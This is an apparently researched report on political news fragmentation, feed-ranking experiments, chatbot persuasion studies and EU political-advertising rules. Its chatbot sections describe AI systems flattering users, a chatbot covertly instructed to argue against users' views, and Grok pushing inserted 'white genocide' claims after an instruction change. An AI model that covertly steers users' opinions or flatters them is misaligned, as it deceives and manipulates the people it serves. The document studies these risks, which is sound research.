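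Few people who got most of their online news from one political side did so for long. Among those who started to get most of it from left-leaning sources, 21 per cent still did so after a month and 2 per cent after six months. For right-leaning sources, the figures were 29 and 6 per cent. Television viewers were between 4.5 and 10 times as likely as online readers to still get most of their news from one side after six months.

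These results are strong evidence against the idea that the web trapped most Americans in bubbles before 2020. However, Muise and colleagues tracked only laptops and desktop computers, and by then many people read the news on their phones. Phones may not have made matters worse, since Yang, Majó-Vázquez and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to news grows less fragmented with an increase in mobile access*, found less fragmentation once they counted mobile use. A more serious gap is that records of visits to news sites omit what people read in their Facebook feeds without clicking through.

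### Facebook in 2020, by site and by story

*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data from Meta on 208 million American users. It compared the political news that users could have seen, given their friends and the pages and groups they followed, with what Facebook's ranking then showed them and with what they clicked on, liked or shared. Ideological segregation was already high in the news users could have seen, higher in what they were shown, and highest in what they engaged with. A large group of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent on the left, and most of the stories that fact-checkers had labelled false circulated there.

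The rise in segregation after ranking, which looks like Pariser's filter bubble, depends on whether one counts by website or by story. If conservatives see one YouTube video and liberals see another, a count by website shows no segregation, while a count by video shows complete segregation. Messing, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that the study found an increase after ranking when it counted by website, but no increase on average when it counted individual stories. Messing had studied the same question while working at Facebook and has an interest in the outcome of the argument, but the figures are from the study he criticises. The study's researchers replied that ranking did increase segregation by story among people interested in politics.

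Counting by story also shows much more segregation, both before and after ranking. So Messing's criticism weakens the case against the algorithm but strengthens the case that the public is divided. It also casts doubt on the earlier research, nearly all of which counted websites, channels or newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to check this by calculating their index for the days of the Virginia Tech shootings in 2007 and the presidential election in 2008, when most visitors had presumably come for the same story. The index was no higher than usual. On quieter days, readers of the same site may have had fewer stories in common.

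### News in 2026

Since those studies, social media and video networks have become the most common way to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. On average, 54 per cent used these networks for news, 52 per cent used television and 51 per cent used news organisations' own sites and apps. The networks now rank first mainly because television and news organisations' sites and apps have each fallen by 12 or 13 percentage points since 2020.

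Most people still combine sources. Only 12 per cent relied on social media and video networks alone, though this was twice the share in 2020. People who followed online creators for news used more traditional media than the average person, and only 3 per cent got news from creators alone.

Short videos make it even harder to measure how much news people share. Twenty per cent of people now get news from TikTok and 26 per cent from Instagram. A survey that asks about outlets will record two TikTok users as sharing a source, even if they have never seen the same video. Most users of both platforms say they come across news while they are there for something else. This can bring news to people who would never open a newspaper, and Fletcher and Nielsen suspected this was one reason online audiences overlapped so much. But if people skip news, a personalised feed could also stop showing it to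 them.

Age may now divide people in their choice of news source more than politics does. In March 2026, Americans under 35 were more than twice as likely as older Americans to say that social media and video networks were the best way to follow the war in Iran. Those over 35 were twice as likely as younger adults to choose television. But most people in both groups were following the war, so they still shared a topic.

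### Changing the feed in 2020

Audience studies can show that people see different things, but they cannot show whether ranking is the cause or what difference it makes. In the months around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics change what consenting users saw, as part of the same project that removed political advertisements.

Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. According to Messing, the results also count against the simple idea of a filter bubble. Facebook's ranking showed people more from both like-minded and opposing sources than a chronological feed did, and less from sources in the middle. For political posts alone,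 it showed them less from their own side.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that most of what American users saw in 2020 came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, although only a small part of it was about politics or news. The researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but they became no less polarised and no less likely to believe false claims.

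The most drastic change was to remove the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and had some of each deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Deactivation had close to zero effect on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate, and did not significantly change an overall score for knowledge. Further analysis suggested that people without Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation. If so, Facebook had been giving its users both more shared facts and more shared errors, which roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

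These experiments are evidence against the belief that changing a feed for a few weeks will reduce political hostility. They are a weaker test of the division claim, because most of their outcomes were attitudes towards parties and candidates, and people can have fewer topics in common without disliking each other's parties any more than before. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small number of people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may also affect what people post, if they learn that angry posts get more attention. A user with a chronological feed would still see those posts.

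### Two experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues later studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), they wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. These made up about a tenth of the average feed. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

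Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate the size of each change with about three years of growth in hostility between American partisans. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), but they point in opposite directions, as they should if the posts were the cause. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment, so the effect may not have lasted.

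Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranked feed that X used in the summer of 2023, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested a feed of their own design. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

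Switching it on moved people to the right on several questions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected hostility between the parties.

The result on priorities is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing division by topic. It shows that a feed can change which issues people think matter most. Such a change reduces what people have in common only if their priorities shift in different ways. Democrats' priorities seem to have changed very little while those of Republicans and independents moved, so the two sides may have drifted apart, but the sample was too small to be sure.

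The ranked feed also contained a smaller share of posts from news organisations, 11 per cent compared with 27 per cent in the chronological feed. Posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42 to 52 per cent, and posts from political activists rose too. News organisations write for a broad audience, so the ranked feed probably left users with less in common. However, it showed Democrats slightly more conservative posts, which made up 9.3 per cent of the political content they saw, compared with 5.4 per cent in the chronological feed.

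### Algorithms, choices and people who avoid the news

Several studies conclude that people's own choices matter more than ranking. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) tracked what 10.1 million American users' friends shared, what the feed showed those users and what they clicked on. They concluded that users' choices did more than the algorithm to limit what they saw from the other political side. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the segregation on Facebook in 2020 came largely from pages and groups, which users decide to follow, rather than from friends.

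But platforms also recommend friends, pages and groups, so an algorithm may have influenced those choices. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to X's ranked feed started to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which contain only accounts they follow, then had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. These users had already followed the accounts the algorithm had shown them, which may be why turning it off had so little effect. Years of recommendations had also helped to fill the chronological feeds in the 2020 Meta experiment, so those feeds were not free of the algorithm's influence either.

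*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) attributes much of the ideological division to users choosing platforms that suit their politics. Changing how any one platform ranks content would do little about this.

People can also avoid the news altogether. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42 per cent of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. The share who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen from 59 to 46 per cent since 2021. Reasons other than personalisation are also likely. In Norway, avoidance rose by nine percentage points in a year when the media reported extensively on a crisis over Greenland and on scandals involving the Crown Princess. Norwegians may have been avoiding the news because all the media were covering the same stories.

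Audience studies are poor at detecting a division between people who follow the news and people who don't. The isolation index counts visits, so someone who never visits a news site does not affect it. Fletcher and Nielsen left out people who used news less than once a month. A country could therefore score well on both measures while a growing part of its population followed no public issue at all. This matters for public debate because a conservative and a liberal who both follow a dispute over a hospital closure can argue about it with each other, but not with a neighbour who hasn't heard of it.

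### The same event in different words

Even people who follow the same story may get very different accounts of it. On the day of a court ruling on immigration, one channel might interview a family facing deportation while another interviews a crime victim. Both audiences would name immigration as the main issue of the day. Viewers of American cable news have also become less likely to hear the other account from a guest. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) cites research finding that after the 2016 election Fox News invited more conservatives, while CNN and MSNBC invited more liberals.

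A shared conversation can also split over time. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) describes a study that mapped how 3.8 million Twitter users discussed twelve subjects. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, liberals and conservatives at first talked to each other but later separated into their own groups, so whether a researcher found one conversation or two would have depended on when they measured it.

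All these measures also count only what each person has seen, not whether it is common knowledge, which requires people to know that others have seen it too. Two neighbours may both watch the same video about the local hospital on their phones, with a counter showing that two million others have watched it. Neither has any reason to think the other is among them, so neither mentions it.

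## What changes when each person gets answers from a chatbot?

Two neighbours who watch the same video about their hospital can argue about it if one of them mentions it. If they each ask a chatbot why the hospital is closing, they may get different answers that nobody else has read. Each answer may also depend on what that neighbour told the chatbot last month.

### How a chatbot fits its answer to the user

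Each time someone sends a message, the company's software puts together one long text for the language model to continue. The text usually starts with the company's instructions, called the system prompt, which users don't normally see. It also includes the user's question and may include stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and passages from web pages the software has just looked up. The model continues this text a word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same person can ask the same question twice and get different wording.

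Any of these can make two people's answers differ, even if nobody intended to tailor them politically. Someone who asks why the council is "shutting our hospital" hints that the council is to blame, and may get different search results from someone who asks about "hospital reorganisation". If the notes describe one neighbour as a nurse and the other as worried about council tax, the chatbot may start with staffing for the first and costs for the second.

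Chatbots can keep extensive notes on their users. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on internal instructions for Meta's personal assistant Muse, that the assistant continuously updates its profiles of users and maps their contacts, including people who don't use Muse.

A targeted advertisement is a fixed text or video, even if only 200 people see it. An opponent who gets a copy can reply to it, and the platform can keep it in an ad library, a searchable public record of political advertisements. A chatbot's answer to one voter exists only in that conversation, and an opponent who asks the same question will probably get a different answer. Outsiders can ask the question hundreds of times and describe the range of answers, but they can't find out what the chatbot told a particular voter unless that voter or the company shows them.

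### How often people ask about politics

More than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their midterm ballots and choose candidates. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a newspaper report about people who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them in. But it finds that Americans mostly ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for political information rather than recommendations, and that they ask for more information near elections.

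Politics makes up a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, or some 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

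Political conversations are a small share of chatbot use, but there could still be enough of them to matter. If every ChatGPT user had just one conversation a week, and discussed politics as often as American Claude users do, there would be about 69 million political conversations a week.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

The earlier experiments with GPT-4 and its successors found that chatbots could change people's minds, but did not compare chatbots with highly skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, and rated the proposal again.

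The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
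|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters reread their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results could have been due to chance.

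The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more and faster. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, as the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up.

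The researchers suggest several reasons why extra claims might persuade, one of which is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing. If that is right, a chatbot with room for 37 arguments can get much of the benefit of tailoring without knowing anything about the reader, whereas a campaign with room for only one has to guess which will work. This may help explain why personal data added so little to the persuasiveness of chatbots in the 2025 experiments.

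Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a fundraising firm. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

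### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Few campaigns could hire world champion debaters, so advertisements are a more useful comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on immigration and the minimum wage. The first measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

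Chatbots also increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The second figure is less reliable because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adjust a result from an earlier experiment with different participants.

Both comparisons are between people who watched a short video and people who had a whole conversation, in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. Outside a paid survey, far fewer people would complete the conversation than watch the video. Based on the immigration figures, a chatbot persuades more people in total only if at least two people complete the conversation for every three who watch the video. If one person talks to the chatbot for every ten who watch, the video persuades more than six times as many.

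The second experiment, in November 2025, tested then-new models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8, though the estimates were imprecise. The same method can have opposite effects on different companies' models. When Chen and colleagues told the models to rely on information, Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0.

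### Adapting to a person's pulse

A chatbot with access to sensors could respond to a person's reactions in the moment, as well as to stored notes about what they are usually like. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people who wore virtual reality headsets and talked to GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, which argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the software also gave the model the person's heart rate and pupil size. Participants did not know this during the first half of the session.

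During that half, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

These differences are large compared with what most studies have found for personal profiles, but 24 people is a very small sample. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the signals, which may have made it sound more confident. In those conversations it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so Wei and colleagues cannot tell whether the signals or the instructions made the difference. To find out, they could give the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate.

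### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss the subject on which the chatbot tried to persuade them. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what effect a chatbot could have in ordinary use, when people talk about whatever they like. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who signed up used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of the information it had stored about them.

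The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random. For 1,422 of them, they added a paragraph to the system prompt telling the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The other participants used the chatbot without this paragraph. The researchers had also randomly assigned 632 of them to have one conversation, after the eight weeks, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four-fifths did so.

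| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points, on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect of 0.034 is only just distinguishable from zero. The one-point shift on the $1,500 payment could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

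The main difficulty was bringing up basic income, which the chatbot did in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. To create more openings, the researchers showed everyone an economics news story and suggested economic topics for discussion. Even so, 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered basic income.

Among people who did encounter the chatbot's case for basic income, views shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after one open conversation. Sentences mentioning basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to bring up basic income heard its case more than twice as often as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

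Part of the tenfold difference may come from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 after three weeks, more than six times the covert effect.

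The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. Its members were 0.14 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to keep using the chatbot afterwards, though they had used it about as much as the control group during the experiment.

### What the experiment leaves open

A company that slips occasional arguments about one issue into everyday conversations will therefore change few minds about it. It could argue more often or more forcefully, but more users would notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade users both effectively and without detection by changing only a chatbot's instructions.

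The experiment tested only one issue, basic income. A chatbot could lean the same way on taxes, crime, schools and immigration, and so might influence people who never talk to it about basic income. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would also give outsiders more chances to detect it. A company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, or use it on people who, unlike the participants in this experiment, don't know that they might encounter persuasive information.

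The experiment also measured opinions rather than knowledge. If a chatbot regularly left out the best evidence for one side, its users might keep their opinions but gradually stop understanding why anyone disagrees with them. A survey about basic income would not detect this, so the experiment provides little evidence about the division claim.

This chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income towards each other. In this respect, its effect was the opposite of the division many people fear.

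### Agreeing with each user, or telling everyone the same

A company that wants people to come back has a reason to make its chatbot agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. If chatbots tell every user that their politics are sensible, a conservative and a liberal could ask the same question and end up with views that are further apart.

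Other people expect chatbots to give users more in common, because a few companies' models answer so many of the world's questions. If those models give everyone much the same account, people who read very different newspapers could learn the same facts.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking about a proposed tax from two accounts, one whose stored notes show support for it and one whose notes show opposition. Suppose they score the answers from −100 (firmly against the tax) to 100 (firmly for it):

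| Chatbot | Answer to a supporter | Answer to an opponent | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters each user | 40 | −40 | 0 | 80 |
| Favours the tax | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flattering chatbot and the neutral one have the same average. A test that used only blank accounts, which contain no notes about the user, could therefore pass a chatbot that tells each real user what they want to hear.

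Some evidence suggests that chatbots give people similar answers. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored messages made largely the same arguments as its general ones. Companies also draw some election information from the same source for all users. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT gives American users vote counts from the Associated Press and registration details from the group Democracy Works. Anyone can check this information against official sources.

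But people who use the same model can get different arguments, because a user can ask for the best case for what she already believes. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots refused to argue their assigned side in only one of thousands of conversations.

Training may also discourage chatbots from contradicting people. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that users had sent to the covert chatbot and had a model write a more openly persuasive reply to each. They scored these replies and the covert chatbot's own with a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average, and 0.76 higher where the open reply mentioned basic income. A company that trained its chatbot on such scores would teach it not to start arguments. However, the reward model had no record of users' opinions, so it may have penalised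 the change of subject rather than the disagreement.

Chatbots that argue with people can bring their opinions closer together. In the open conversations about basic income, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations against the policy and opponents moved 0.22 in favour. Chatbots that flatter people might push their opinions further apart. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outdid human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who had agreed with the proposal relatively little beforehand, and by 3.7 points among those who had agreed with it more. AI can therefore probably strengthen opinions people already hold. But these models were being used to persuade, and a chatbot that only agrees with people may have less effect.

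### When the owner does the steering

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, sinus treatments and other unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Tufekci wrote about the episode in the *New York Times*, and Velez and colleagues open their paper with it.

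This was close to the opposite of micro-targeting. Whoever changed the instructions did not need to know anything about the users, who got the same claims whatever they believed. Steering like this would not divide the public, and could even give people a shared false belief. The users resemble the "mass" that Mills contrasted with a public, because they can answer back to the chatbot, but other users don't hear them and the instructions stay the same.

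A chatbot's owner can influence politics without inserting its own claims into the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides in a campaign rely on the same company's model, the company can favour one side by deciding which positions the model will generate arguments for.

Grok's claims were easy to spot because they had nothing to do with the conversation and many of its replies appeared publicly on X. A more careful change would take longer to find. If an outsider had 20 ordinary conversations with the covert chatbot in the basic income experiment, the subject would have only about an even chance of coming up, and a single mention would not look suspicious. The outsider could save time by asking about jobs and taxes, but would also need to express different opinions from different accounts, because the chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with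 others. A slant that is the same for everyone is easier to find because it can be detected from any account.

Chatbot companies say they aim for balance. OpenAI tests its models for political bias and designs ChatGPT to be objective by default, without hiding relevant facts to nudge users. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that people who ask Claude about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". These commitments come from the same companies that could use their chatbots to influence users' opinions.

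### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest plans. By late August, the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries.

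OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisements appear separately from answers and don't influence them. The company accepts no political advertising and does not place other advertisements near conversations about politics. It also forbids people to use its products to create or distribute campaign messages on a large scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This rule would apply, for example, to software that used OpenAI's models to text thousands of voters in support of a candidate.

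OpenAI can choose advertisements using the current conversation and, if the user allows personalised advertising, past conversations and stored memories. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promises safeguards against narrow targeting. But the company itself holds a record of people's worries and plans, often in their own words, whereas Kosinski and colleagues had to infer users' traits from their taste in things like music and curly fries.

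Meta uses conversations in a similar way but, unlike OpenAI, sells political advertising in the United States. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose advertisements and other content on its platforms. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* reports that Meta excludes sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views.

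This exclusion may protect people less than it appears to. EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the FTC to suspend the practice, partly because conversations with a chatbot can reveal political views. Even someone who never mentions politics gives a weak clue to how they vote by asking about hunting licences or about renting a flat in the city centre. If Meta's system learned that people who ask about hunting tend to click on one party's advertisements, it could show them more of those advertisements.

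The change also affects ordinary posts. According to The Decoder, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking can expect to see more posts and groups about hiking. A private conversation with a chatbot can therefore make two neighbours' feeds less alike, even if neither has followed anyone new.

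## Can political persuasion be kept in public view?

Lawmakers and platforms designed most remedies for micro-targeting with paid advertisements in mind. Public records of advertisements address the secrecy claim, and limits on the use of personal data restrict profiling. Neither does much to address the division claim, since publishing every advertisement would not give two neighbours a topic in common. People worried about division have tried changing how platforms rank posts or bringing citizens together to talk.

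### What an ad library records

Facebook opened its Ad Library in May 2018. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), the library shows each political advertisement, who paid for it, how much they spent, and a breakdown of its viewers by place and demographic group. Other advertisements appear only while they are running, without details of spending or audience. If Facebook fails to recognise an advertisement as political, nobody can look it up after the election.

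Some of the figures are approximate, so *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) had to use upper and lower bounds for what each advertisement cost and how often it appeared. The audience breakdown describes the people the platform reached, who may differ from those the campaign chose. Meta has published targeting information since May 2022, but the public library only summarises it for each advertiser. The summary might show that an advertiser aimed one of its two advertisements at people interested in NPR, the public radio network, and the other at people interested in *Duck Dynasty*, a reality series about a family of duck hunters. It would not show which audience got which advertisement, which a reporter looking for contradictory promises needs to know. A separate Meta dataset for researchers links targeting choices to individual advertisements.

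No ad library lists the people who saw an advertisement, and publishing their names would seriously invade their privacy. If a campaign uploads a list of voters to target advertisements, outsiders can learn that it used a list but not who was on it. Text messages, phone calls and chatbot conversations do not pass through a platform's advertising system, so they do not appear in its ad library.

### The advertisements that go missing

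Meta relies first on advertisers to declare that an advertisement is political. It then uses software and human reviewers to look for undeclared political advertisements, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025). In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues checked the results for 33.8 million advertisements from 215,030 advertisers. For every 100 undeclared advertisements that Facebook flagged as political, it missed 161. Michigan Public (2021) reports that 55 per cent of those it flagged in the United States were not political.

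Many campaigns declare their advertisements, so these figures do not mean that most political advertising was missing from the library. But they suggest that a group that wanted to hide its advertisements had a fair chance of keeping them out of the library by not declaring them. The Australian study cites an estimate that Meta's systems did even worse in the European Union, failing to detect 92.3 per cent of undeclared political advertisements.

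Critics of ad libraries often object that hardly any voters will search one. Defenders can reply that reporters and opponents will do it for them, as they did with Future Coalition PAC's opposite messages about Kamala Harris. This works better in a presidential race than in a council election that no reporter covers. In Titova's model, publicity removes the challenger's advantage only when voters learn what the other group was told. A platform could help by linking each advertisement to the other versions the sponsor is running.

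### What the European Union now requires

The European Union has gone further than ad libraries with Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The text on EUR-Lex defines political advertising broadly. The definition applies to messages spread "by any means", normally for payment, through in-house activities or as part of an advertising campaign. Such messages count if they come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or are made on their behalf, unless they are purely private or commercial. Such messages from anyone else count if they are both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, how people vote or the making of a law. Personal opinions and ordinary journalism do not count.

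An online advertiser may use personal data to target such a message only under three conditions:

- Whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned.
- That person must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- Nobody may use sensitive data for profiling, even with consent. Sensitive data includes political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation.

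A party that wants to reach parents who are angry about a school closure can use data that the parents gave it directly, if they agreed to political advertising. It cannot use software to infer which of them probably support the party. It also cannot use a data broker's list, because the broker did not get the data from the parents themselves. Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt, unless the party uses personal data to choose who gets which message.

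The same conditions apply when a platform uses personal data to decide who sees an advertisement. A law that restricted only the advertiser's choices would not have covered the skewed delivery that Ali and colleagues found.

Each advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also mention any targeting and lead to a notice with further details, including the amount spent and its source. For targeted advertisements, the notice must describe the groups targeted, the kinds of data used and any use of AI in targeting or delivery. A searchable European repository is to keep every online political advertisement and its notice for seven years. Journalists and rival parties can also ask advertising companies for information, but the companies have up to a month to answer, so the information may arrive after the election.

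These rules would have made it harder for Future Coalition PAC to hide its backers, but they do not stop a party from telling different things to different people who have consented. In the Vienna experiment by van Gils and colleagues, voters gained most when they knew the sender's interests and everyone got the same message. Of these two conditions, the EU requires only that voters know the sender's interests.

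### Google and Meta leave the market

The two largest sellers of online political advertising stopped selling it in the EU before the regulation applied. Google withdrew on 22 September 2025, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), and Meta on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blames "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". UTS (2026), an Australian university, points out that the law also threatened a business model that depends on users' data. Politicians can still post on both companies' platforms, but cannot pay to promote their posts.

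Google also closed its archive of European political advertisements. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) says this deleted seven years of history. Meta merged its political library into its general ad library, which Liberties found less useful. The EU's repository was supposed to fill the gap, but The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that it opened only on 12 October 2026, as a voluntary pilot. The European Commission had not yet announced when advertisers would have to use it.

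Until then, the public depends largely on what advertisers publish about themselves. During the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc's researcher tracked 65 campaigns on a website set up by the media industry. Only 43 listed the media they had used. The party D66 ran the largest campaign of the election, worth €2.4 million, and did not say where it had advertised. In its first year, the regulation therefore left outsiders with less information about online political advertising than before, mainly because of how the companies responded to it.

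### Hungary and Cyprus under the bans

The first major test of the bans was Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. The governing party, Fidesz, and its allies had relied heavily on online advertising. Krekó and Molnár, in *The Houdini Ads*, calculate that government-affiliated groups spent about €1 million a month on political advertising on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, which was 87 per cent of the €10.6 million total.

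After the bans, most major political advertisers disappeared from the libraries, but some kept running advertisements without declaring them political. A pro-government group, the National Resistance Movement, paid to promote nine AI-generated videos, one of which showed the opposition leader Péter Magyar in a straitjacket. Meta eventually labelled 89 of the 94 advertisements as political, after the group had spent at least €148,000. The most popular video got 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people, so many people must have seen it repeatedly. Comparable videos that the group did not pay to promote got 14,000 to 57,000 views.

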